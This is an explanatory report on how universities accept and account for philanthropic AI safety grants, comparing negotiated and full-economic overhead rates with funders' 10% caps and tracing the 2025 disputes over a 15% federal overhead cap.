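# Philanthropic AI safety grants and university funding rules

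## How universities take in and spend research money

AI safety is research aimed at preventing harm from artificial intelligence, especially from systems more capable than today's. University academics do part of this work, mostly on grants, and much of the grant money comes from private philanthropies. Universities, however, have built their accounting around government funders. A philanthropic grant can be awkward to accept if it pays less overhead than the university charges, lasts for less time than a doctorate takes, or is offered to the academic personally.

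The largest philanthropic funder of AI safety work is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and Wendy Schmidt set up Schmidt Sciences, which funds scientific research and has an AI safety programme. The Long-Term Future Fund pools donations and makes small grants, many of them to individuals. Its median AI safety grant has historically been about $25,000, a tenth of Open Philanthropy's. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity, supports research on how AI systems can cooperate with each other and with people. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body, but academics also apply to it for money to study alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what their developers intend.

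Published grants for research into the risks of advanced AI came to about $111 million in 2024, according to one tally. Roughly $88 million of that came from philanthropy, including $64 million from Open Philanthropy. The rest came from the US National Science Foundation, OpenAI and a fund that AI companies set up. The total is two years old and probably too low even for 2024, because the tally has no separate entry for Schmidt Sciences.

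### From application to spending

The academic who will lead a research project, called the principal investigator (PI), writes the grant proposal and drafts a budget. The PI is accountable for the project to both the university and the funder. Before the proposal is submitted, staff in a central office calculate salaries using the university's own pay scales, add overhead, and check the funder's terms for any the university could not agree to.

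Philanthropic proposals go through such offices too. UC Santa Cruz's *Open call* (2026), a notice to science faculty, relayed an invitation from Coefficient Giving for projects that bring people into AI safety work. Coefficient Giving takes these applications from individuals as well as organisations, and makes most decisions within three months. The university still asked academics to notify its Office of Foundation Relations and file an intake form ahead of internal deadlines. At the University of California, which includes Santa Cruz, an academic whose private funder refuses the university's overhead rate needs an exception before submitting the proposal, and the university "strongly discourages" exceptions.

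If the funder approves the grant, the university becomes the host institution, which signs the agreement, receives the money and employs the staff. The money is a sponsored award if it comes under an agreement with conditions, such as a budget, reports or deliverables, and a gift if a donor gives it for a purpose and is owed no deliverables, though universities have their own tests for telling the two apart.

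A professor usually cannot accept a research grant personally, because the laboratory, the payroll and the legal duties that come with them belong to the university. The *Standard terms and conditions of grant* of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's largest public research funder, make this unusually clear by using "You" to mean the research organisation throughout. The organisation has ten working days to accept the offer. It is responsible for the research and the money, whoever does the work, and is "wholly responsible for staff funded from the grant". The academic is the "grant holder", who provides intellectual leadership and manages the project overall. Even a fellowship, which UKRI awards on the merits of one named person, goes to an organisation that must employ the fellow for the full length of the award.

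The organisation also bears the penalties for late reporting. If the final expenditure statement has not arrived three months after the grant ends, UKRI takes back 20% of what the project spent, and after six months it takes back everything. A professor who signed alone would carry that risk personally. American universities also generally let only designated officials sign for research money. An academic can sometimes take a grant privately for work outside the university job, but then cannot put a postdoc on the university payroll.

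Once the university has signed, it opens an account for the project and the PI recruits. A PhD student needs funding for the whole degree, usually about five years in the United States and three and a half to four in Britain. A postdoctoral researcher needs a contract of one to three years, often two. Many grants are shorter than a PhD, and some are shorter than a postdoctoral contract.

From then on the PI decides what the project needs, and the university pays the bills and keeps the records. UKRI requires timesheets from research staff who split their time between activities, and it expects professional procurement staff to review any contract above £25,000 before purchasing begins. UKRI recovers any unspent money. If the PI moves to another university, the grant may move too, but both organisations and UKRI have to agree in writing, and UKRI advises allowing at least four months for the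 transfer.

### Direct and indirect costs

Direct costs are costs that an accountant can tie to one project. In a machine learning laboratory, most of them are postdocs' salaries and PhD students' pay and tuition. Other direct costs include rented cloud processors, fees for querying a company's language model, payments to data labelers, flights to conferences, and sometimes a server.

Indirect costs, or overhead, are the costs of running the institution, which all its projects share. Sacramento State's *Indirect Cost Campus Sharing Plan* lists utilities, cleaning, heating and cooling, payroll and accounting, procurement and libraries among them. A machine learning laboratory uses all of these, as well as the ethics board that reviews any experiments on volunteers and the lawyers who read its data licences. Working out each project's exact share of these costs would be impractical, so universities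 charge overhead by formula.

The division between direct costs and overhead is sometimes odd. A server is a direct cost, but the electricity it uses is ordinarily overhead. UKRI lets a project charge unusually high electricity use directly if the university accounts for it separately, and a group that trains large models on its own machines might well qualify. A laptop for someone hired only for the grant is a direct cost, but UKRI expects the university to supply laptops for existing staff unless the work needs a more powerful machine than usual.

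### The American negotiated rate

Each US university negotiates the percentage rate at which it recovers overhead on federal grants. It negotiates with a single agency that acts for the whole government. The eCFR's *Uniform Administrative Requirements, Cost Principles, and Audit Requirements for Federal Awards* (2024), the online text of the federal rules, calls this agency the "cognizant agency for indirect costs." It is the Office of Naval Research for MIT and the Department of Health and Human Services for many other universities.

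The university first adds up what it really spent in a past year. UT Southwestern, a medical school in Dallas, explained the process to its staff in UT Southwestern's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) Regarding the Transition to the New F&A Rates* ("F&A", for facilities and administrative, is the federal term for overhead). For an agreement of May 2025, it documented its costs in the year to August 2023: space, utilities, general purpose equipment, administrative salaries, maintenance. Accountants then work out how much of such spending supports research, and divide:

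rate = indirect costs of research ÷ modified total direct costs of research

The agency reviews the proposal and negotiates the rate with the university. Agreements usually last one to five years, according to the University of California's *Federally-Negotiated Rate Agreements and Federally-Negotiated Rates*. UT Southwestern negotiated a 66% rate for on-campus research, which applies until August 2028.

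A rate has two parts. The facilities part covers buildings, equipment, maintenance and libraries. The administrative part covers offices such as payroll, purchasing and compliance. The federal government has limited the administrative part to 26% since the 1990s, according to *Capped Costs, Increasing Pressures* by the National Education Association, a teachers' union. So at least 36 points of a 62% rate are for facilities. The limit also explains why so many universities charge exactly 26% for off-campus research, which does not use their buildings.

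The percentage applies to modified total direct costs, which is the direct budget less certain items. The University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Facilities and Administrative Cost Rates* has the full list of exclusions:

- equipment that costs $10,000 or more per item
- other capital expenditures
- patient care
- tuition remission
- rent for off-site facilities
- scholarships and fellowships
- the part of each subaward (money passed on to another institution) above $50,000

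The equipment and subaward thresholds rose in July 2026, from $5,000 and $25,000 respectively. The usual reason for the exclusions is that a large purchase or a tuition bill adds little to the finance office's work or the wear on the building, so the overhead charged on it would be disproportionate.

Suppose a laboratory asks for $250,000 for one year: $90,000 for a postdoc, $45,000 for a PhD student's pay as a research assistant, $30,000 for the student's tuition, $60,000 for a server, $20,000 for cloud computing and $5,000 for travel. The university excludes the tuition and the server when calculating indirect costs, which leaves a base of $160,000. The rate applied to that base varies considerably between universities. The University of Oregon's *Colleges and Universities Rate Agreement* (2026) lists 49% for research on campus, Lehigh University's rate is 65%, and MIT's *Federal Research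 Facilities and Administrative (F&A) Rates* lists a provisional 62%, which may change when MIT and the Navy finish negotiating.

| University | On-campus research rate | Rate or agreement date | Overhead on the $160,000 base | Total grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lehigh University | 65% | To June 2027 | $104,000 | $354,000 |
| MIT | 62% | To June 2027, provisional | $99,200 | $349,200 |
| University of Nebraska–Lincoln | 56.5% | Agreement of April 2026 | $90,400 | $340,400 |
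| University of Oregon | 49% | To June 2027 | $78,400 | $328,400 |

At MIT's 62% rate, overhead in this budget comes to about 40% of the direct costs and 28% of the whole grant, though people often take the rate to be the share of each grant dollar that the university keeps. Overhead's share of a grant depends heavily on what the laboratory buys. A laboratory that buys a large server will not pay overhead on it, but one that rents processors in the cloud normally will, because cloud computing is not on Nebraska's list of exclusions. If the laboratory in the example spent the server's $60,000 on cloud computing instead, its overhead at MIT's rate would rise by $37,200.

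Rates also move over time. MIT charged 68% in the 2010 fiscal year and 50.6% in 2020, before climbing back to 62% in 2026.

The White House budget office requires federal agencies to accept a university's negotiated rate for indirect costs, with some exceptions (OMB, 2023). The requirement does not apply to private foundations, and several AI safety funders pay no more than 10%. In 2025 the National Institutes of Health, the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation each announced a flat 15% rate, and universities sued. Congress then used its spending bills for the 2026 fiscal year to block a 15% cap. Because of that, the budget office's proposed broad new rule on federal grants would leave negotiated rates unchanged, according to *Proposed OMB Rules Would Have Wide-Ranging Effects on Federal Grantmaking*, an analysis by NAICU, an association of private colleges. The White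 House cannot make the rule final before mid-December 2026, as Knott (2026) reported in *AAU and Others Warn Congress That Trump Is Changing Grant Rules*.

### Full economic costing in Britain

British universities use full economic costing, which means they calculate everything a project will cost, including its share of buildings and central services, and put that total in the application. UKRI, their main public funder, then pays 80% of it, with a few exceptions, and the university agrees to cover the remaining 20% from its own resources. American universities with a negotiated rate instead ask federal agencies for overhead on top of a project's direct costs.

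The budget has three kinds of cost. Directly incurred costs are amounts the project actually spends and an auditor can check, such as a postdoc's salary or a cloud computing bill. Directly allocated costs are estimates for resources the project shares with other work, such as buildings ("estates") and often the PI's time. Indirect costs cover central services such as finance, IT, personnel and the library.

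Universities in this system charge overhead as a sum per researcher, whereas American universities charge it as a percentage of spending. Each university adds a margin for future investment to the total expenditure in its accounts, then divides the result among its activities according to how staff spend their time and how much space they use. This produces an annual charge for each full-time researcher. For 2025–26, UKRI's *Funding assurance programme* gives lower and upper quartiles for indirect costs across universities of £57,503 and £68,839. Estates costs add between £7,328 and £11,707 for researchers who do not need a laboratory, which would include most people in machine learning.

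One example is a one-year project with one full-time postdoc and a tenth of the PI's time, at the lower-quartile charges. The salaries and other figures here are again invented. The postdoc costs £55,000, the PI's time £10,000, and computing and travel £20,000. Overhead is £64,831 per full-time researcher, or £71,314 for 1.1 researchers. The full economic cost is therefore £156,314, of which UKRI would pay £125,051 and the university £31,263.

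The British overhead charge is based on staff, so doubling the same project's computing would not change its overhead. Under an American rate, each extra dollar of cloud computing normally adds overhead. PhD students add nothing to the British charge, because UKRI treats postgraduate training as outside the method and does not allow universities to count students when they calculate overhead.

In practice the university's share is often more than a fifth. UKRI acknowledges in *Research financial sustainability* (2026) that applicants sometimes budget for less staff time, without reducing the project, to get under a scheme's limit or look more competitive to reviewers. UKRI then pays 80% of a budget that understates the project's cost.

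## Overhead caps and the costs they leave unpaid

Philanthropic funders of AI safety usually leave a university with more unpaid costs than UKRI does. They generally pay a project's direct costs in full, but most cap overhead at 10%, while an American university's negotiated rate is often 50–60%.

### The funders' caps

Coefficient Giving's *Policy on Indirect Costs* limits overhead at universities and community colleges to 10% of total direct costs. A laboratory with $100 of direct costs may therefore ask for up to $110. A request for $100 that included $10 of overhead would break the rule, because $10 is about 11% of the remaining $90.

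Before Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving, its *Policy on Indirect Costs* set the same limit and gave the same sample sum. Coefficient Giving has since added that the university receiving a grant may not charge overhead on money it passes on to partners. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) for technical AI safety research, on which the funder expected to spend about $40 million, also limited overhead to 10% of direct costs, though the funder would consider paying the money as a gift where a university waives overhead on gifts.

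Other funders copied the rule. The FTX Future Fund, a short-lived philanthropy funded with money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, adopted it in 2022. OpenAI set the same limit for its 2023 Superalignment grants, which funded research on controlling AI systems more capable than people. It asked applicants to check beforehand that their university would accept the limit.

The Cooperative AI Foundation also caps overhead at 10% of direct costs. Its grants have ranged from £10,000 to £385,000, with a median close to £150,000, according to its *Research Grants 2025*. A grant of the median size can include at most about £13,600 of overhead.

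According to its *FAQs*, Schmidt Sciences pays no overhead unless the award agreement expressly allows it, and applicants should otherwise leave overhead out of the budget. If the agreement allows it, overhead may be up to 10% of the total award. The programme manager or another office must approve the rate in advance, and applicants must list the amount on its own line in the budget.

Schmidt Sciences' recent AI safety calls have been less restrictive than its default policy. In 2026 it invited proposals of up to $5 million or more for its Science of Trustworthy AI programme, and told applicants only that indirect costs must be at or below 10%. The same year it joined Google DeepMind and others in a call on the safety of interacting AI agents. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* gives the example that overhead on a $1 million award from Schmidt Sciences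 should not exceed $100,000, which is 10% of the total award. The foundation's own 2025 cap was also described as 10%, but was calculated differently.

Low overhead caps are common among American foundations. Carnegie Mellon University's *Foundation Indirect Cost Policies* (2023) lists dozens of foundations' rates for its faculty. Many pay no overhead, and many others pay 10%. The Ford Foundation pays 20% and the MacArthur Foundation pays 29%. MacArthur's rate is the highest for research on the list, and it is about half the rate MIT charges the federal government.

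### A cap on direct costs and a cap on the total

If overhead is 10% of the whole award, direct costs are the other 90%, so overhead is 10/90, or 11.1%, of direct costs. More generally, a share *s* of the total equals *s*/(1 − *s*) of direct costs.

Schmidt Sciences' cap allows $100,000 of overhead on a $1 million award, and Coefficient Giving's allows $90,909. On a $5 million award, the university would get about $45,000 more under Schmidt Sciences' cap, and the laboratory would get that much less. This difference is small compared with the shortfalls described below, but a budget that uses the full overhead allowance under Schmidt Sciences' cap will exceed Coefficient Giving's.

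The two ways of calculating the limit are easy to confuse. Giving What We Can, a charity that passes donations on to other organisations, adopted Open Philanthropy's rule in 2022. Its *Policy on indirect costs* (2022) first explains the limit as 10% of the grant, then reproduces the sample calculation, in which 10% of the grant is over the limit.

Many small foundations don't state which costs their overhead percentage applies to. The University of California therefore requires both the rate and the base in writing before it accepts a funder's limit, and its campuses must ask for clarification if either is unclear.

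A capped rate can apply to total direct costs or to modified total direct costs, the smaller base used for federal grants. Universities have a reason to prefer the larger base, since it brings in more overhead. Stanford applies a private funder's reduced rate to total direct costs. Harvard does the same unless the funder forbids it, under its *Policy for the Application of Indirect Costs to Sponsored Awards* (2013). On a project with $500,000 of total direct costs and a modified base of $400,000, a 10% rate brings in $50,000 on the larger base and $40,000 on the smaller one.

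### Calculating the shortfall

The unpaid overhead is what the university would have charged at its negotiated rate, less what the funder pays:

shortfall = rB − cD

Suppose a project has total direct costs of $500,000, of which $400,000 count as modified total direct costs. At its negotiated rate of 55%, the university would recover 55% of $400,000, or $220,000, in overhead. A funder that caps overhead at 10% of total direct costs pays $50,000, which leaves $170,000 unpaid.

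The laboratory receives $500,000 either way, but the funder pays $550,000 in total instead of $720,000. If the cap were 10% of the total award, the funder would pay $55,556 in overhead and leave $164,444 unpaid. Under Schmidt Sciences' default of no overhead, the shortfall would be the full $220,000.

Projects of the same size can leave very different shortfalls because the formula applies the university's rate and the funder's rate to different bases. Each dollar of salary, travel or cloud computing adds 55 cents to the university's charge but only 10 cents to the funder's payment, so the shortfall grows by 45 cents. A dollar spent on tuition or a large server adds nothing to the university's charge but still adds 10 cents to the funder's payment. The table applies the formula to five invented budgets of $500,000, in which each postdoc costs $90,000 and each PhD student costs $45,000 in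 pay and $30,000 in tuition.

| What the $500,000 buys | Modified base | Overhead at 55% | Unpaid under a cap of 10% of direct costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four postdocs, $140,000 of cloud computing | $500,000 | $275,000 | $225,000 |
| Salaries and cloud computing, with $100,000 of tuition or servers | $400,000 | $220,000 | $170,000 |
| Six PhD students, $50,000 of cloud computing | $320,000 | $176,000 | $126,000 |
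| Two postdocs, $320,000 of servers | $180,000 | $99,000 | $49,000 |
| A technician at $50,000, $450,000 of servers | $50,000 | $27,500 | None; the university gains $22,500 |

The shortfall disappears when the modified base is less than *c*/*r* of direct costs, which is 18% here. Few research projects have a base that small. A machine learning group that rents its processors and pays for access to companies' models has a base close to its total direct costs, because nearly everything it buys is included.

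At MIT's rate, the one-year, $250,000 budget in the previous section would leave $74,200 of overhead unpaid under a 10% cap if the laboratory bought its server, and $111,400 if it rented cloud computing instead. The university has to cover this shortfall, which the government would pay on a federal grant.

A funder can reduce the shortfall by supplying computing instead of paying for it. Schmidt Sciences lets applicants request time on its own machines. At a university with a 55% overhead rate, each dollar of cloud computing that a laboratory no longer has to buy would lower the shortfall under Schmidt Sciences' cap by about 44 cents.

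The lead university recovers less overhead when part of the money goes to partners. If one partner receives $100,000 of the $500,000, Coefficient Giving allows the lead university overhead of only 10% of the remaining $400,000. Under its negotiated rate, the university would also have charged overhead on the first $50,000 of the partner's share.

The overhead rate can also change during the grant. A federal award generally keeps its starting rate, but MIT may charge foundation awards whatever rate is in force when the money is spent. MIT's rate rose from 51.8% to 59% between the 2021 and 2023 fiscal years. On a base of $400,000, each added percentage point costs $4,000, and a funder with a fixed cap pays none of that increase.

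The comparison also applies to British universities. The one-year project in the previous section had £85,000 of salaries, computing and travel, and £71,314 of overhead. A funder that counted the full £85,000 as direct costs and added 10% for overhead would leave £62,814 unpaid. UKRI would leave £31,263 unpaid, about half as much.

### Who covers it

MIT has the most explicit system. Its *Under-recovery of F&A Costs* states that MIT does not waive or reduce overhead on any sponsored research project, because the costs exist whether or not the funder pays them. When a funder doesn't pay them in full, another MIT account has to pay the difference. How much one more project adds to these costs is disputed.

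Most of that money comes from the central administration, and departments ration it. Since fiscal year 2024, MIT has given its schools an annual allocation for shortfalls, which they divide among departments and laboratories. *Under-recovery and Research@MIT app* (Mann and Cariolo, 2025) explains to research administrators how to request it. The PI or an administrator files a request, a departmental administrator attaches the proposal and its budget, and the department head approves it, declines it, sends it back or passes it to the dean. All this should happen before the proposal goes to the funder. A department can add its own money and carry it into the next year, but it loses any of the central allocation it has not used.

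A department head with a fixed allocation therefore chooses between colleagues' projects. Covering the $170,000 in the worked example would use as much of that allocation as several smaller foundation grants. The central money is also meant for faculty, so a research scientist who wants to lead a project needs an exception from the dean. MIT's *Sponsor-Specific Under-recovery Guidance* lists a few awards for which MIT pays the whole shortfall centrally, including the Simons Foundation's awards that help postdocs move to independent positions. The list includes no AI safety funders.

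Since November 2025, Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences and its engineering school have required foundations to pay at least 15% overhead on everything in the budget except capital equipment. Harvard FAS's *Indirect Costs* describes this as a pilot. If a funder caps overhead below 15%, the school will accept the grant only if the principal investigator finds the money to cover the difference.

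For the $500,000 project with no capital equipment, overhead at 15% is $75,000 and a funder with a 10% cap pays $50,000, so the PI has to find $25,000. If $100,000 of the budget were for servers, the gap would be $10,000. The PI may cover the gap with discretionary money, or by charging the grant for something Harvard would otherwise have paid for, such as part of the PI's academic-year salary. As a last resort, the PI can ask for a waiver, which in Arts and Sciences has to go through the dean's office if it is above $50,000.

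The 15% minimum is far below Harvard's full charge. The two schools expect companies to pay at least 68.5% on the modified base, or $274,000 on a base of $400,000. A PI who reaches the 15% minimum would still leave the school about $199,000 short.

Harvard FAS exempts some early-career awards from the minimum. The funder must have designed the opportunity specifically for early-career researchers, and the PI must be untenured and within ten years of the PhD. The Cooperative AI Foundation's early-career track, which offers up to £100,000 for up to a year, appears to qualify. It is less clear that a start-up package from Open Philanthropy's 2025 call would, because the call was open to researchers at every career stage.

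Stanford's negotiated overhead rate for on-campus research was 54% in the 2026 fiscal year. Its *Indirect (F&A) Cost Waivers* allows the university to accept a lower rate if the funder has a written, public policy that it applies consistently, or if a public call for proposals sets the limit. A funder's wish to spend less on overhead for one award is normally not enough. Stanford keeps a list of funders it has already approved.

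Funders publish their caps on public web pages, in similar words, because a published cap lets the PI's research office approve the lower rate under an existing rule. Without one, a Stanford PI needs a special waiver, and the university may consider whether the funder could afford the full rate and whether the waiver is fair to colleagues whose projects pay it. Stanford also reserves the right to charge more on later grants if it learns that the funder has paid another university a higher rate, so one exception to a cap may lead to others.

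Stanford collects a separate infrastructure charge on awards that pay 0% overhead, and Stanford's *Rates* (2021) puts that charge at 8%. If the funder has a written policy against paying indirect costs, the PI or department pays the charge from another account, which comes to $40,000 on $500,000 of spending. Under Stanford's *Infrastructure Charges*, a department that needs permission to pay on the funder's behalf must refuse the money if it does not get that permission. An award that pays 10% overhead avoids the charge, so the difference between Schmidt Sciences' default rate and its maximum matters a good deal to a Stanford professor.

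The University of California keeps a similar list of funders whose overhead limits it has verified. To be listed, a funder must apply its limit to all grantees and deal with the campuses often. A small or new AI safety funder might well fail the second test. Each of its grants would then need separate approval, and the campus is supposed to consider whether the project is worth the lost revenue, even when the funder's policy is genuine. PIs have no authority to negotiate or accept a lower rate.

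Other universities differ in how readily they accept low overhead. According to the University of Illinois' *What is the appropriate F&A rate for use on non-profit, foundations*, the university generally accepts reduced rates from nonprofits and asks for 10% of total direct costs when the funder has not named a figure. At the University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC), the vice president for research may recommend turning down an award with little or no overhead because the university has a limited ability to absorb the loss, according to UMBC's *Facilities and Administrative Cost Waivers*. An academic at a university with a small endowment can thus lose a grant that a colleague at MIT could accept.

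Universities apply stricter overhead rules to companies than to charities, which matters for AI safety because AI developers fund some of the outside research. MIT does not allow an overhead shortfall on awards from for-profit sponsors, and Stanford will not consider waivers for them. Stanford reviews companies' charitable foundations case by case. The University of California cites a state auditor's ruling that reduced overhead for a company is a gift of public funds. The university may still make an exception for a company's published grant programme if researchers owe the company nothing but reports. OpenAI's 2023 grants would have been hard to classify because OpenAI was then a nonprofit that controlled a for-profit company.

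### Charging overhead items directly

The remaining way to reduce the shortfall is to move some of the overhead into the direct budget. A foundation's cap applies to the costs it counts as indirect, which Coefficient Giving defines as general operating and administrative expenses not allocated to or identified with a specific project. The salary of a manager who works only on the funded project falls outside that definition, though the university might ordinarily pay it from overhead.

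When a funder pays less than the federal overhead rate, Harvard tells its researchers to include rent, utilities, office supplies and administrative support for the project in the direct budget wherever possible.

The AAMC, which represents American medical schools, budgeted a similar project under federal rules and under the Gates Foundation's. The federal budget totaled $1.4 million, including $360,000 of overhead. The Gates budget included only $126,000 of overhead, but it also charged $65,000 for a project manager, $60,000 for facilities and laboratory space, and $50,000 for data and IT. Those three charges covered three quarters of the difference in overhead. Biomedical laboratories use more expensive space than machine learning groups do, so an AI safety project would probably recover less for facilities. It could more plausibly charge for a project manager or for the person who maintains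 its computing cluster.

Suppose the $500,000 project adds $80,000 for a part-time manager and a share of rent, which the university would otherwise have covered from overhead. The funder pays the $80,000 plus $8,000 of overhead on it, so the grant rises from $550,000 to $638,000 and the shortfall falls from $170,000 to $82,000. If the funder will not raise the total, the $88,000 comes out of the research budget.

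The funder has to agree to the items. The Grable Foundation in Pittsburgh, for example, pays no percentage for overhead but will consider specific administrative expenses if the budget justifies them, according to Carnegie Mellon University. A flat "administrative fee" would be hard to justify as a direct cost under a policy like that or under Coefficient Giving's definition.

Federal accounting rules set the other limit, even though the grant is private. A university must consistently treat costs incurred for the same purpose in similar circumstances as either direct or indirect. Northern Arizona University's guide to the rules repeats the reason, which is to avoid charging federal awards twice. If a foundation pays a manager's salary directly and the university leaves that salary in the pool of costs used to calculate its negotiated indirect rate, federal agencies pay part of a salary that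 the foundation has already covered.

A laboratory is most likely to run into trouble over administrative salaries. On a federal award, these are normally overhead. According to the University of Maryland, Baltimore's *Direct Charging of Administrative and Clerical Salaries to Federal Awards*, a university may charge them directly only if the work is integral to the project, the people doing it can be specifically identified with the project, and the university does not also recover the cost as overhead. A laboratory might have one grant from the National Science Foundation and another from Coefficient Giving, with one administrator who books travel and orders supplies for both. Charging half of the administrator's salary to the philanthropic grant while treating the other half as overhead would be difficult to defend, because the work is the same. It would be much easier to defend charging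 that grant for a manager hired to run a large study for Coefficient Giving, with duties nobody performs on the federal project.

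## Whether low overhead caps are justified

The case for a 10% cap has four premises:

1. The funder is giving its money for safety research.
2. Overhead beyond what a project adds to the university's costs buys no more of that research.
3. A computational project adds little to those costs.
4. Universities already accept low overhead from other foundations.

If all four are true, a safety funder that paid the negotiated rate would spend a large part of each grant on things it doesn't want to fund.

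Suppose the funder has $500,000 to spend. If it pays 10% overhead on direct costs, about $455,000 goes to research. If it pays 55% on all direct costs, about $323,000 does. The difference of $132,000 would employ a postdoc at $90,000 a year for nearly a year and a half. The gap narrows if the university exempts some spending, such as tuition, from overhead. If a fifth of direct costs were exempt from the 55% rate, research would get about $347,000.

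Overhead pays for things that safety research needs, such as electricity for servers and staff to run a postdoc's payroll. Even a funder that cares only about research therefore has a reason to pay for whatever the project uses, whether the budget lists it as a direct or an indirect cost. The dispute over low caps is about how much overhead a project uses.

### Average and marginal cost

A negotiated rate is an average across all of a university's research. The marginal cost is how much overhead would rise if the university took on one more project.

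Suppose a university has $110 million of overhead on a $200 million base, a rate of 55%. At that rate, it would charge $220,000 of overhead on the $500,000 project from the previous section. But accepting the project doesn't change the university's library bills or the interest it pays on its buildings. If the extra payroll work, contract review and electricity cost $20,000 and the funder pays $50,000 toward overhead, the university is $30,000 better off, even though its accounts show a shortfall of $170,000.

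That reasoning works for one project but weakens as projects accumulate. One more postdoc can use a spare desk, but forty need another floor, and at some point the contracts office has to hire more staff. A university also can't get rid of a building this year, but over twenty years it can decide not to replace one, so most overhead eventually depends on how much research the university does.

The choice of which grant counts as the extra one is also arbitrary. A safety funder that pays only marginal cost assumes that somebody else has already paid for the building. Every other funder could assume the same, and then nobody would pay for it. Four scholars of innovation accept in *Commonwealth of Massachusetts v. National Institutes of Health*, a brief in the lawsuit over federal overhead, that universities can afford foundation grants that pay little more than marginal cost, provided that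 other funders support the indirect costs (Azoulay, Gross and colleagues 2025). The four work at research universities and were arguing against a federal cap, and the concession helped them explain why federal agencies should pay more than foundations do. Still, their condition fairly describes when a low cap is harmless.

### How much a computational project adds

Machine learning research needs no animal houses or sterile rooms, so it should be cheaper to host than biology. The saving would come mainly from the facilities part of the overhead rate. Azoulay and colleagues report that Princeton's 64% rate consists of 38 points for facilities and 26 for administration, and Michigan's 56% rate consists of 30 and 26. Both universities would still charge 26% on a project that used no facilities. On a $400,000 base, that is $104,000, about double what a funder with a 10% cap would pay.

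British figures support the same conclusion. At the lower-quartile charges for a researcher who needs no laboratory, central services account for almost nine tenths of the overhead and the building for the rest, so cheap space reduces only a small part of the charge.

These figures are all averages, so they don't measure how much one more machine learning project adds to a university's central costs. A better test would compare those costs before and after a machine learning group grew.

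The negotiated rate looks most excessive for cloud computing. At 55%, a laboratory that spends another $100,000 on rented processors adds $55,000 to its overhead, though the university does little more than pay the invoices. Staff require more from the university, because each person needs a desk, a payroll record and IT support. Suppose a $500,000 project spends $300,000 on staff and $200,000 on cloud computing. A charge of 26% on the staff alone would bring in $78,000, or 15.6% of direct costs. This rough estimate suggests that a fair charge for a project with a lot of computing could be closer to a foundation's rate than to a negotiated one.

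### Who makes up the difference

When a foundation pays less than the average overhead, the university makes up the difference from tuition, endowment income, donations or other money it could have used elsewhere. In the 2023 fiscal year, universities' own money already made up 25% of their research funding, compared with 55% from the federal government and 6% from foundations, according to the government survey that Azoulay and colleagues cite.

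Federal overhead payments help maintain the buildings and offices that foundation projects use. But federal agencies do not simply cover what foundations leave unpaid. The base for the negotiated rate includes foundation projects, so a new project can reduce a university's income even if it adds no overhead. Suppose the invented university has $110 million of overhead and a $200 million base, of which $110 million is federal, and foundations add $10 million of new projects that cause no extra overhead. At the next negotiation, the overhead is spread over $210 million, and the rate falls from 55% to 52.4%. The university then recovers about $2.9 million a year less from federal agencies, while foundations with a 10% cap pay it $1 million. If the university's administrative costs were so far above the federal limit that only the facilities part of the rate fell, the federal loss would be about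 half as large, but still more than the foundations pay.

Universities nevertheless accept such grants. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal medical research agency, emphasized this when it tried to cap its own overhead payments. Its notice to grantees cited an analysis of 72 universities, of which 67 were willing to take grants with no overhead (NIH, 2025). Of the other five, Harvard required 15%, the California Institute of Technology required 20%, and MIT, Michigan and the University of Alabama at Birmingham refused to go below their federal rates.

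The count is weaker evidence than it looks. MIT, for example, accepts grants that pay overhead below its federal rate and covers the shortfall itself. A university may accept a grant at a loss because it wants to keep a professor or train students, so its acceptance does not show that the overhead was unnecessary.

Whether universities can keep doing this depends on the share of their research that foundations support. The table assumes a university with $100 million of direct research costs and overhead of 55% on all of them.

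| Direct costs funded by foundations | Unpaid overhead under a 10% cap | Share of the university's total overhead |
|---|---|---|
| $6 million | $2.7 million | 5% |
| $20 million | $9 million | 16% |
| $50 million | $22.5 million | 41% |

A university could probably cover $2.7 million, but covering $22.5 million every year would require cuts elsewhere. The effect also depends on whether foundation money adds to federal grants or replaces them. When it replaces them, the university still has nearly all its overhead costs but recovers 45 cents less for each dollar of direct costs.

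AI safety funding is far below that scale. The roughly $111 million of published grants in 2024 was about 0.3% of the more than $35 billion that NIH spent on grants in fiscal 2023. The subsidy to safety research is minor for a whole university, but it matters more to a computer science department that has to cover shortfalls from a fixed allocation, particularly if several of its professors win safety grants in the same year.

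### The dispute over a 15% federal cap

On 7 February 2025, NIH announced that it would pay 15% overhead on every grant, including existing ones, from 10 February. Its reasoning was similar to the safety funders'. It wanted as much money as possible to go to research, and it pointed out that universities "readily accept grants from" foundations that pay much lower rates. It listed the Gates Foundation at 10% for universities, the Moore and Robert Wood Johnson foundations at 12%, and the Templeton, Packard and Rockefeller foundations, among others, at 15%.

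Azoulay and colleagues objected that foundation rates are not comparable, because many foundations pay for some overhead items directly and apply their percentage to a larger base. NIH also compared percentages calculated on different bases when it contrasted an average overhead "rate" of 27–28% with universities that charged more than 50%. The average was overhead's share of total funding, equivalent to 38–39% of direct costs, while the rates above 50% apply only to modified direct costs. Universities' negotiated rates have risen from a median of about 43% to 56% over forty years, but the overhead they recover has stayed at around 35–45% of direct costs.

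The economists estimate that the cap would have cost institutions $7 billion a year, or 17% of an average institution's NIH funding, if NIH had applied the 15% rate to all direct costs. In the table's example, a 15% rate on $55 million of federally funded direct costs would reduce overhead recovery from $30.25 million to $8.25 million. That $22 million loss is about eight times the $2.7 million that foundations leave unpaid when they fund $6 million of the research.

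Three more agencies announced 15% caps that spring, and universities and their associations challenged all four caps. The dates below come from updates by AAU, an association of leading research universities; *First Circuit Holds NIH Rate Caps Unlawful* (2026), a summary by the law firm Venable; and *Higher Education Associations Fight Federal Cuts to Indirect Cost Rates*, by the American Council on Education (ACE).

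| Agency | Cap announced | Trial court ruled against it | End of the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Institutes of Health | February 2025 | April 2025 | Government let the Supreme Court deadline pass, April 2026 |
| Department of Energy | April 2025 | June 2025 | Government dropped its appeal, March 2026 |
| National Science Foundation | May 2025 | June 2025 | Final by April 2026 |
| Department of Defense | May 2025 | October 2025 | Government dropped its appeal, February 2026 |

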